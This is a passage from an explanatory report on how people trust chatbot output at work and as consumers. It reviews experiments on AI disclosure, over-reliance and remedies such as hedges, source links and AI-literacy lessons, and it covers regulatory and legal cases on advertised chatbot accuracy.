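Chatbots can also save people time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month field experiment that gave about half of several thousand office workers, chosen at random, an AI assistant built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent at least two hours less on email each week, but about as much time in meetings as before. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

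In a 2023 online experiment, Noy and Zhang found benefits for writing more generally. Professionals with access to ChatGPT spent about 40% less time on tasks such as short reports and delicate emails, and graders scored their work about 18% higher. The higher scores show that people can write faster without passing on worse work, at least in short tasks.

Saving two hours a week on email adds up to more than eight hours a month, while recipients of workslop in the preprint reported losing about 3.4 hours a month. This comparison favours AI, but we can't subtract one figure from the other to get the net saving, because software recorded the time spent on email, while people estimated the time they lost to workslop. Some of that lost time would also have gone on colleagues' poor work without AI, and the savings and losses may fall on different people.

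### How colleagues judge the sender

Recipients who know that a colleague used AI often think less of that person, even when they like the message. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) showed this with emails congratulating a team on reaching its goals. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study. Each of 1,158 American professionals read one of eight scenarios, in which the email came from either the participant or their supervisor and AI had done anything from light editing to most of the writing.

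When a supervisor had used AI only lightly to write an email, 83% of participants thought the supervisor sincere. When AI had done most of the work, 40% to 52% did, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Only 25% considered the supervisor the author of a mostly AI-written email if they didn't see the prompt, compared with 93% for light editing. Yet participants rated the heavily AI-written emails as no less effective, and sometimes slightly more so. Most also said they were comfortable with supervisors using AI for this purpose.

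Praise is a demanding test of AI-assisted writing, because part of its value is the effort someone put into it. Participants said AI was more acceptable for factual updates and routine reminders. The researchers also told them exactly how much AI had contributed, information that real emails rarely include.

The loss of trust isn't limited to managers. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in each one people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who used AI fell by 20%. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, and it fell most when someone else exposed their AI use. Schilke and Reimann think this happens because people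 see AI use as less legitimate, meaning that it doesn't fit their idea of how the work should be done.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that AI users correctly expect colleagues to judge them harshly. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier presentation of three of the experiments, reports that people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

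Some of this is a reasonable inference. If AI may have written the code, good code is weaker evidence that the engineer is skilled, just as tidy minutes are weaker evidence that Tom was careful. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated engineers' competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineers had used AI, and that the drop was larger for women and older workers. The inference can't be the whole explanation, because AI use doesn't make a woman's code worse evidence of her skill than a man's.

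A 2026 study led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found a much larger effect. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time if they had. The supervisors didn't base this decision on the quality of the report, so they had less information than Acar's reviewers. Their decision was also yes-or-no, and a small shift in opinion can change many decisions of that kind.

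### When nobody mentions the AI

Most real messages come with no note about AI use, and readers are poor at detecting it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rewrite each post with four different prompts. Each of 214 people then read one original and three rewritten posts, without knowing that AI was involved, and rated them on five-point scales.

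The researchers had predicted that readers would find the rewritten posts more trustworthy, but the average difference was only 0.016 points. The margin of error rules out a difference much larger than a tenth of a point in either direction. Ratings of transparency, which covered how clear a post was and whether readers could see what it was based on, also hardly differed.

The participants then saw the posts again and judged whether a human had written them without AI. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and otherwise undecided. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the rewritten ones, mainly because they tended to assume that a person had written a post. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help disguise the posts. Participants spotted 45% of the posts rewritten with that instruction, compared with 39% when the prompt was just "Refine this post."

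One prompt asked the model to make the post more exciting and add an idea that wasn't in the original. Readers rated these posts about 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than those from the simplest prompt. Only Claude's versions scored significantly higher than the human originals. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers found the AI-invented content more trustworthy, but participants rated whole posts, not the added ideas, and the prompt also changed the text in other ways. Still, the result shows that an invented addition needn't make readers suspicious, which is a problem if the person posting doesn't check it.

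Colleagues may do better than these readers, who didn't know the writers and saw no names. Priya might notice three levels of headings in a message from Tom, who never normally uses them. But Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found that people assume a human wrote a message when they know nothing about how it was written. The University of Michigan reports that people in this position formed positive impressions of the sender, while those who knew about the AI judged the sender harshly. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than other people, Molnar told PsyPost.

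### Why people trust their own chatbot but not a colleague's

In the experiments on wrong answers, people readily accepted what a chatbot told them, yet they think less of a colleague who sends them a chatbot's work. These findings mostly concern different judgements, since someone can believe a message and still resent that the boss didn't write it. In Cardon and Coman's study, people considered the email effective and the supervisor insincere. How people judge the sender also depends on the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports much less criticism of people who use AI for code or schedules than of those who use it for social tasks, where effort is a sign of caring.

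Knowing that AI wrote a text can lower people's opinion of it. In an experiment described in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew ChatGPT had written it rated it less effective and lower in quality, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

People who consult a chatbot choose to do so, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments the more sceptical participants may have left the chat closed. A colleague who receives an AI-written report didn't choose to consult a chatbot, and may have wanted the sender's own judgement, since they could have asked a chatbot themselves.

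People are also more forgiving of their own AI use than of other people's. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says employees assume they read their own AI-assisted emails carefully, but imagine that a manager didn't take the time. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, Celiktutan and colleagues found that people overestimate their own contribution to work they produce with AI because they believe they used it only for inspiration. So Tom may think of the summary as his own work, while Priya, if she knew, would think of it as the chatbot's.

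We don't know how much each explanation contributes, because the studies here used different people, tasks and measures. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same wrong answer when they get it by asking a chatbot and when a colleague forwards it.

Distrust of colleagues who use AI also does little to protect anyone from errors, because it depends on knowing that AI was involved. Duke Fuqua's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that this distrust can lead employees to hide their AI use altogether. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that participants viewed disclosed AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly, but recipients who don't suspect AI use aren't making that comparison.

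Priya would have learned more from a note that Tom had checked the decisions against the recording than from a label saying that AI wrote the summary. But even that note might have reduced her trust in him. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people added that a human had reviewed the AI's work.

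## What helps users tell right answers from wrong ones

A label saying that AI wrote a text doesn't show the reader which parts are wrong. Companies and researchers have tried other remedies, including warnings, statements of uncertainty, links, search buttons and lessons. A remedy works if people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers and keep accepting its right ones. Several studies of these remedies measured only one of these results, and some measured neither.

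### Why more wariness can mean more mistakes

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and its user accepts every answer. A warning then makes the user reject ten of the answers but doesn't help them tell which are wrong. On average, they will reject one wrong answer and nine right ones. If they can answer half of these questions correctly on their own, they gain half a point from rejecting the wrong answer and lose four and a half from rejecting the right ones, so their score falls from 90 to 86.

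The same calculation works for any user who becomes equally warier of right and wrong answers:

**Change in score = extra share of answers rejected × (user's own accuracy − chatbot's accuracy)**

In the example, this is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.04, a loss of four correct answers in 100. The formula assumes that the user does equally well on the questions the chatbot gets right and those it gets wrong. If the chatbot were right only half the time, the warning would not lower this user's accuracy, and it would help someone who was good at searching the web. Most of the experiments below used chatbots that were wrong half the time, so they make wariness look more useful than it would be with a good chatbot.

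People reject good advice outside controlled experiments too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations students had with ChatGPT while taking quizzes. In 46, the student ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance but still got the answer wrong, so recognising good advice isn't always enough.

### General disclaimers

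The simplest remedy is a general warning, like the one under ChatGPT's text box. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a conversation with a fictional chatbot about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. About half first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings. Many participants may not have taken the notice in, since 55% failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but the result was similar when the researchers excluded them.

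Everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was correct, so the experiment could test only whether the disclaimer made people doubt good information. The lack of an effect is reassuring on that point, but it doesn't show whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors.

There is some evidence that disclaimers can help. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), researchers had a language model describe its own limitations and attached the text to every piece of its advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, report that this disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. It is unclear why a fixed notice would help people accept right answers, but it may have made them read the advice more closely. The researchers who tested it acknowledge that the effect may not last once people see the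 notice every day.

A more specific warning can tell people when to be careful. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people read a short warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. The warning significantly reduced over-reliance. Because the results on warnings are mixed, it is hard to say how much users lost when chatbots stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers.

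### Uncertainty stated in the answer

A chatbot can also state how sure it is of an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), the study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts, compared two ways of doing this. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, half of which were wrong.

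In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
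| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People without AI got the most answers right, probably because nearly all of them searched the web. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges searched the web for only about a fifth of the questions.

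However, the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74%), so the occasional "I'm not sure" seems to have made them more careful in general. That helped because the AI was wrong half the time, but the same caution could lower their scores with a chatbot that was nearly always right.

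Hedges are more informative when they match the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations worded to match that confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people prepared answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a separate uncertainty score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

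None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the chatbot more often. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking through web searches and links.

The highlighting may mislead people because it shows how predictable each word was, not whether the statement is true. A model can assign similar probabilities to two harmless synonyms and then assign a very high probability to a false name. Readers may also assume that the unhighlighted words are correct. Similarly, a detailed diagram may make readers think someone has already checked the argument. These explanations are guesses, because the three displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty.

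### Links and contradictions

Links to sources did better on both tests. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable links, both or neither.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. But links also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The benefit of links probably depends on whether the sources are relevant and whether people open them.

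People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. Highlighting them seems more useful than a general warning because it points to a specific problem the reader can judge. It wouldn't catch every error, though, since a chatbot can give a consistent argument for a false answer.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

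Other tools leave the checking to the user. In the quiz with the warm and neutral chatbots, Yazan and colleagues put a web search button below each answer and let people use any other source, but people still relied too much on the chatbots. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, not on the question or on whether the chatbot was right. Most people visited ordinary websites either for all six questions or for none, although 115 of the 199 participants said they checked selectively.

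People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites or AI tools and more likely to send the same chatbot another message, which is a weak check. Liao and Sundar tested a verification button, but it lowered trust in false health advice only among people who clicked it.

Surveys that ask people whether they check a chatbot's answers could greatly overstate how often they do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw no hedges said they had used the AI's linked sources for an estimated 75% of the questions, but the software recorded clicks on the links for only about 3%.

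In the quiz, people who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, answered more questions correctly. Visits to ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest asking another AI to reduce over-reliance, but their results support this only weakly. People who used more AI tools weren't more accurate on the questions where they used them most, so they may simply have been better at this kind of quiz.

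The benefit of using other AI tools also appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, using them had no clear link to answering correctly. So a second AI may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones.

The result for ordinary websites may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked topics on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page listed more species for Venezuela. Checking would probably work better for a question that an official website answers clearly.

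The quiz also showed that doubt can both help and harm. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in the belief that a question was too difficult for it multiplied a person's odds of answering correctly by about 2.5. When the chatbot was right, the same increase cut those odds by nearly 80%. Overall, the doubters did slightly worse.

People who said they were familiar with AI terms did better on the quiz when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly worse when it was right. They didn't check its answers more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. But they rated their own knowledge after the quiz, and the researchers didn't test whether teaching people these terms would improve their results.

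### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot could also help people work out an answer for themselves. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* contrasts AI that acts as a "coach" with AI that acts as a "crutch". It describes *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a study that Rani, Danry and colleagues presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers.

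The study followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, they judged whether some news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Both scores came from tests people took just after using the chatbot, although MIT News describes the drop as a comparison with performance before the study started. Accuracy at the start of the sessions, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

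Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger fall. They had no comparison group that did the same tests without AI, so they can't tell how much of the fall the chatbot caused.

The evidence for coaching is weaker still, because nobody compared a coaching chatbot with an ordinary one. The study used a single chatbot that was instructed to persuade people of the right answer and sometimes asked guiding questions. Another language model then sorted the conversations by the strategies they contained. Guiding questions were correlated with people detecting fakes better afterwards (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly worse during the conversation, though the second result could easily be due to chance.

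Even the first result is fragile, because guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48 cases analysed, leaving only eight without them for comparison. The researchers also defined 21 strategies, and testing that many would produce about one significant result by chance alone. Not every question helps, since asking people how confident they were was associated with much worse detection afterwards (−0.42).

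The study also provides little evidence about whether people can catch a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had removed six news items that the chatbot judged wrongly, leaving participants with few or no false verdicts to reject. Its main relevance to overtrust is that people who let a chatbot do the checking may get worse at it themselves. Coaching might prevent that, but Danry told MIT News that it involves "a trade-off between speed and effort". For example, someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes won't want to answer a series of guiding questions.

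### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short text could help people use ChatGPT better. They randomly divided 36 final-year school students in Estonia into two groups. One read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, while the other also read about how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong.

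| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 19% | 37% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second row was statistically significant. The lesson made students warier without clearly making them better at spotting errors.

Across both groups, students who rejected a wrong suggestion solved the puzzle about a third of the time. Those who rejected a right one couldn't solve it, because the researchers had removed the suggested answer from the remaining choices. If both groups were equally good at solving puzzles after rejecting a wrong suggestion, the full lesson lowered the average score by about eight percentage points. The loss would be smaller in everyday use, where someone can reject a chatbot's answer and then reach the same answer on their own.

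The study had only 36 students, so it could have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. So short lessons don't always backfire, but a teacher who tests only whether students reject more wrong answers could miss that they also reject more right ones.

A longer, more practical lesson had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for middle-school students, who then used a chatbot for science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 students attended the workshop and 40 did not. Those who attended asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, versus 28% for the others, and judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

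The better judgement matters more than the extra questions because it suggests the students had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They had learned why chatbots fail and what to do about it, such as giving more context. The researchers present the result as a short-term change in habits and don't expect two hours to produce lasting expertise.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they relied on AI even though they knew it could be wrong. Some said that relaxed deadlines gave them time to do research instead of delegating the work. The researchers argue that students also need to know something about the subject before they use AI, or they will have no basis for judging its answers. Motivation alone isn't enough, because people with AI did worse on the film questions than people without it even when money was at stake.

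Familiarity with AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This is a reason to measure students' confidence as well as their knowledge, though it doesn't show that lessons about AI cause overconfidence.

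### Learning from mistakes

People might learn a chatbot's limits by using it. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Of those surveyed, 54% reported oversimplified answers and 42% reported outdated information.

After getting bad answers from ChatGPT, eight of the people interviewed used it less for the same task, while three carried on as before. Four said they trusted it less, but three came to trust it more once they saw its advantages. One of these three had also started checking its answers after first catching a mistake. These changes are compatible because a person can learn to use a tool for some tasks and avoid it for others.

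Some advantages of chatbots, such as speed, have nothing to do with accuracy. People also can't learn from mistakes they don't notice. One interviewee said that on unfamiliar subjects, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth." The interviews record a few people's memories of older versions of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether experience made anyone better at rejecting wrong answers.

Good experiences can make users less careful too. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students who trusted an AI after early successes seemed to check its later suggestions less closely. They were somewhat aware of this, since their estimates of their own over-reliance correlated modestly with their behaviour (0.36). The researchers propose showing people how often they accept the AI's suggestions. This could prompt useful reflection, but a high acceptance rate is a problem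 only if many of the suggestions are wrong.

Experience is most likely to help when people quickly learn the right answer, as some students did in Jones and colleagues' experiments and programmers do when their code fails.

### Why companies limit hedging

Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots sound sure. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. People rated the system about equally trustworthy with and without the hedges, so they may have found it less useful but no less honest. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also notes that users prefer answers that sound more certain. A company that added more hedges might therefore lose users to a competitor whose chatbot was wrong just as often but sounded more certain.

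How much hedging reduces people's willingness to use a system may depend on the wording. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce it, and people who saw them agreed with hedged answers less often than with unhedged ones (71% compared with 85%). The study measured people's intentions after eight questions, not whether customers cancelled a subscription, so hedging could lose a company more or less business than these results suggest.

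Companies also have good reasons to limit hedging. A chatbot that adds "I'm not sure" to everything doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and may lead them to reject good advice. If its confidence estimates are poor, it will hedge some correct answers and leave some false ones unmarked. A user who has learned to rely on the hedges could then be worse off than if there were none.

This is a stronger argument against blanket warnings than against hedges that closely follow a model's accuracy. A company could test such hedges by showing them to a random group of users. It would need to count how many wrong answers users accepted, how many right answers they rejected, and how many users came back the next day.

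### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Study | Evidence | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | German experiment with 508 people | No significant effect on trust or credibility | All the information was correct |
| | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Less over-reliance and less under-reliance | May fade with repetition |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | *I'm Not Sure, But…* | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% | People were less willing to use the system; hedges were random |
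| Detailed displays of uncertainty | Villavicencio and colleagues | No reliable gain in accuracy | Highlighted words increased agreement; the diagram reduced checking |
| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues | More right answers accepted and fewer wrong ones | Higher confidence and fewer follow-up questions |
| Optional web search | Yazan and colleagues | Over-reliance persisted | People who trusted chatbots most checked least |
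| Guiding questions | Rani and colleagues | Weak correlation with better detection of fake news afterwards | Slower; no direct test of coaching |
| Short text about ChatGPT | Puppart and Aru | No significant fall in wrong suggestions accepted | Students rejected more right suggestions |
| Two-hour workshop | *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Better judgement of answers and more follow-up questions | Evidence is short-term |
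| Experience of errors | Zhan and colleagues | Some users reported more caution | Usefulness can raise trust; unnoticed errors teach nothing |

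## Legal limits on claims about accuracy

Hedged answers, links to sources and lessons for users all leave people to find a chatbot's mistakes themselves. Advertising law limits what a company can promise before people use the chatbot. It is strictest about measurable claims, and most chatbot marketing makes vaguer ones.

### Measurable claims and puffery

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A company that calls its program "98% accurate" without evidence breaks this rule even if a later test gives the same figure.

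The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a decision by the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own review body, explains that the amount needed depends partly on how hard the evidence is to gather and how much harm a false claim would do. Tests should also match the way people ordinarily use the product. This could matter for chatbots, which companies usually test under favourable conditions.

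Vague praise, such as "brilliant", usually needs no evidence. Lawyers call it puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

Many advertisements imply a factual claim without stating it. The lawyer Bilal Sayyed explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the FTC can rely on its own reading of an advertisement if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the words. Otherwise the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey of what consumers understood.

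Lawyers can disagree about whether a slogan implies a claim. In a draft policy of July 2026, the FTC quoted marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It argued that such companies had promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for the best output their technology allows. Sayyed considers much of this language puffery.

The table gives a probable reading of several claims under US law. No regulator has ruled on the ones about GPT-5.

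| Claim | What someone could test | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "98 percent" accurate (an AI detector) | How many texts it classifies correctly | Needs evidence |
| About 45% less likely to contain a factual error (GPT-5) | Both models' error rates on the same questions | Needs evidence |
| "The best answer, every time" (GPT-5) | Whether some answers are wrong, but hardly what is "best" | Unclear |
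| "Expert-level intelligence" (GPT-5) | Performance against experts, once someone chooses the task | Unclear |
| "Like an expert in your pocket" | Very little | Puffery to Sayyed, part of an implied promise to the FTC |
| "Brilliant" | Nothing | Puffery |

"Expert-level" doesn't specify a subject, a test or an error rate, though it sounds like a measurement. The FTC would probably have to show that reasonable people understood the term as a promise about medical answers before treating that promise as false.

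Experiments on product descriptions give the idea of puffery some support, since calling a travel bot a professional or a shrewd executive barely raised people's expectations of it. But the landing pages in Morabito and colleagues' experiment affected people's judgments of a model's intelligence before they used it. A company can therefore raise expectations without saying how often its chatbot is right.

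### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives a likely reason. The model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but customers were submitting marketing copy. Good results on academic papers wouldn't have supported a claim about all kinds of text.

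An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be slightly unfair. The press release applies the 53% figure to general-purpose content, while the legal analysis applies it to AI-generated text outside academia. If the legal analysis is right, the figure measures how many AI texts the detector caught, but not how often it mislabeled human writing as AI. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and never mislabeled human writing would be more useful than a coin toss, though it would still fall far short of 98%.

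The FTC finalized the order in August 2025. Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years. It included no fine, but each violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Because Workado settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

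The rule applied to the detector would also apply to a chatbot advertised as right 98% of the time. The evidence would be harder to produce, because people ask chatbots about almost anything and the measured accuracy would depend on the mix of questions. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing.

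### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General accused the company of making false and misleading statements about its products, and said the advertised figures were likely inaccurate (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

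A claim that severe hallucinations occur less than once in 100,000 summaries would need a lot of evidence, if that is what the figure refers to. Someone could check 300,000 summaries, find no severe hallucinations, and still be only about 95% confident that the true rate was that low. The result would also depend on the definition of "severe". A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy could be dangerous, but a tester who counts only invented statements wouldn't include it.

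Pieces agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products truthfully and to make sure hospital staff knew how far to rely on them. It paid no financial penalty. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement therefore doesn't establish how often the software was wrong.

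This software writes summaries instead of holding a conversation, so it isn't a chatbot either. But it is more relevant to overtrust in chatbots than Workado's detector is, because its output is fluent text and a busy doctor may not check every line against the patient's record.

### Microsoft's productivity claims for Copilot

The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for businesses. Copilot includes a chatbot, then called Business Chat, and tools inside Word, PowerPoint and other programs. NAD is part of the self-regulatory system the advertising industry set up in 1971, so it can recommend changes but can't impose fines.

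Microsoft advertised that 67% of users "say they are more productive" at six weeks, 70% at ten weeks and 75% after that. The figures came from its survey of 885 business users, who rated how far they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits. NAD accepted that the survey produced these percentages, but found that it measured only how productive people felt. In its view, the exact percentages and periods made the claim sound like a measurement of actual productivity, and the word "say" didn't correct that impression. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

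Microsoft replied that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. That may be true, but their perception is a poor measure of how much they gain, since people can overestimate how well they did with AI even when it helped them.

During the review, Microsoft also withdrew claims that Copilot helped people finish everyday tasks 29% faster and write first drafts 43% faster. It said it did so in the ordinary course of business, and NAD didn't examine whether the claims were true.

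NAD also considered the claim that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data". It took "seamlessly" to mean that people could move between programs without interruption and with fewer manual steps. In this context the word was more than puffery, because it implied something NAD could check. Business Chat could produce only text, which users had to copy and paste into Word or PowerPoint, so NAD recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose this limitation.

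NAD didn't require Microsoft to disclose every limitation. Copilot couldn't summarise documents above a certain length, but NAD let Microsoft leave this out of the advertisement because the company's data showed that very few people ran into the limit.

Microsoft disagreed with NAD's view of what its advertising implied, but said it would follow the recommendations. Microsoft had pointed out that business customers could ask questions during a sales process that typically took about nine months. NAD replied that later information can't correct a misleading advertisement. By the same reasoning, a warning in Copilot's terms of use wouldn't excuse one.

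### DeepSeek and other chatbots in Italy

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated whether the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek had told users only that they were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only". The authority opened the case in June 2025 because it thought this notice didn't make the risk of false answers clear. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, the authority suspected an unfair commercial practice.

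The authority closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek made binding commitments, and Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported the decision in January. DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent banner in Italian below the box where people type, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. It tells users to always verify the chatbot's responses. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, although both it and the authority recognised that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

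On 30 April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced similar outcomes for the French company Mistral and for NOVA AI, a service from a Turkish company. All three companies agreed to put permanent warnings below the chat window and to give people clearer information before they register or pay. NOVA AI also agreed to explain that it only gives people access to other chatbots, without combining or processing their answers. The authority found no infringement in any case, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that it imposed no fines.

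Bareis had found Mistral's landing page relatively sober, so even a company that avoids wild promises can face questions about its warnings. The new banners are general disclaimers, and experiments have given mixed results on whether such disclaimers help people reject wrong answers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to compensate a customer who relies on false information from its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduced fare, but couldn't get a refund.

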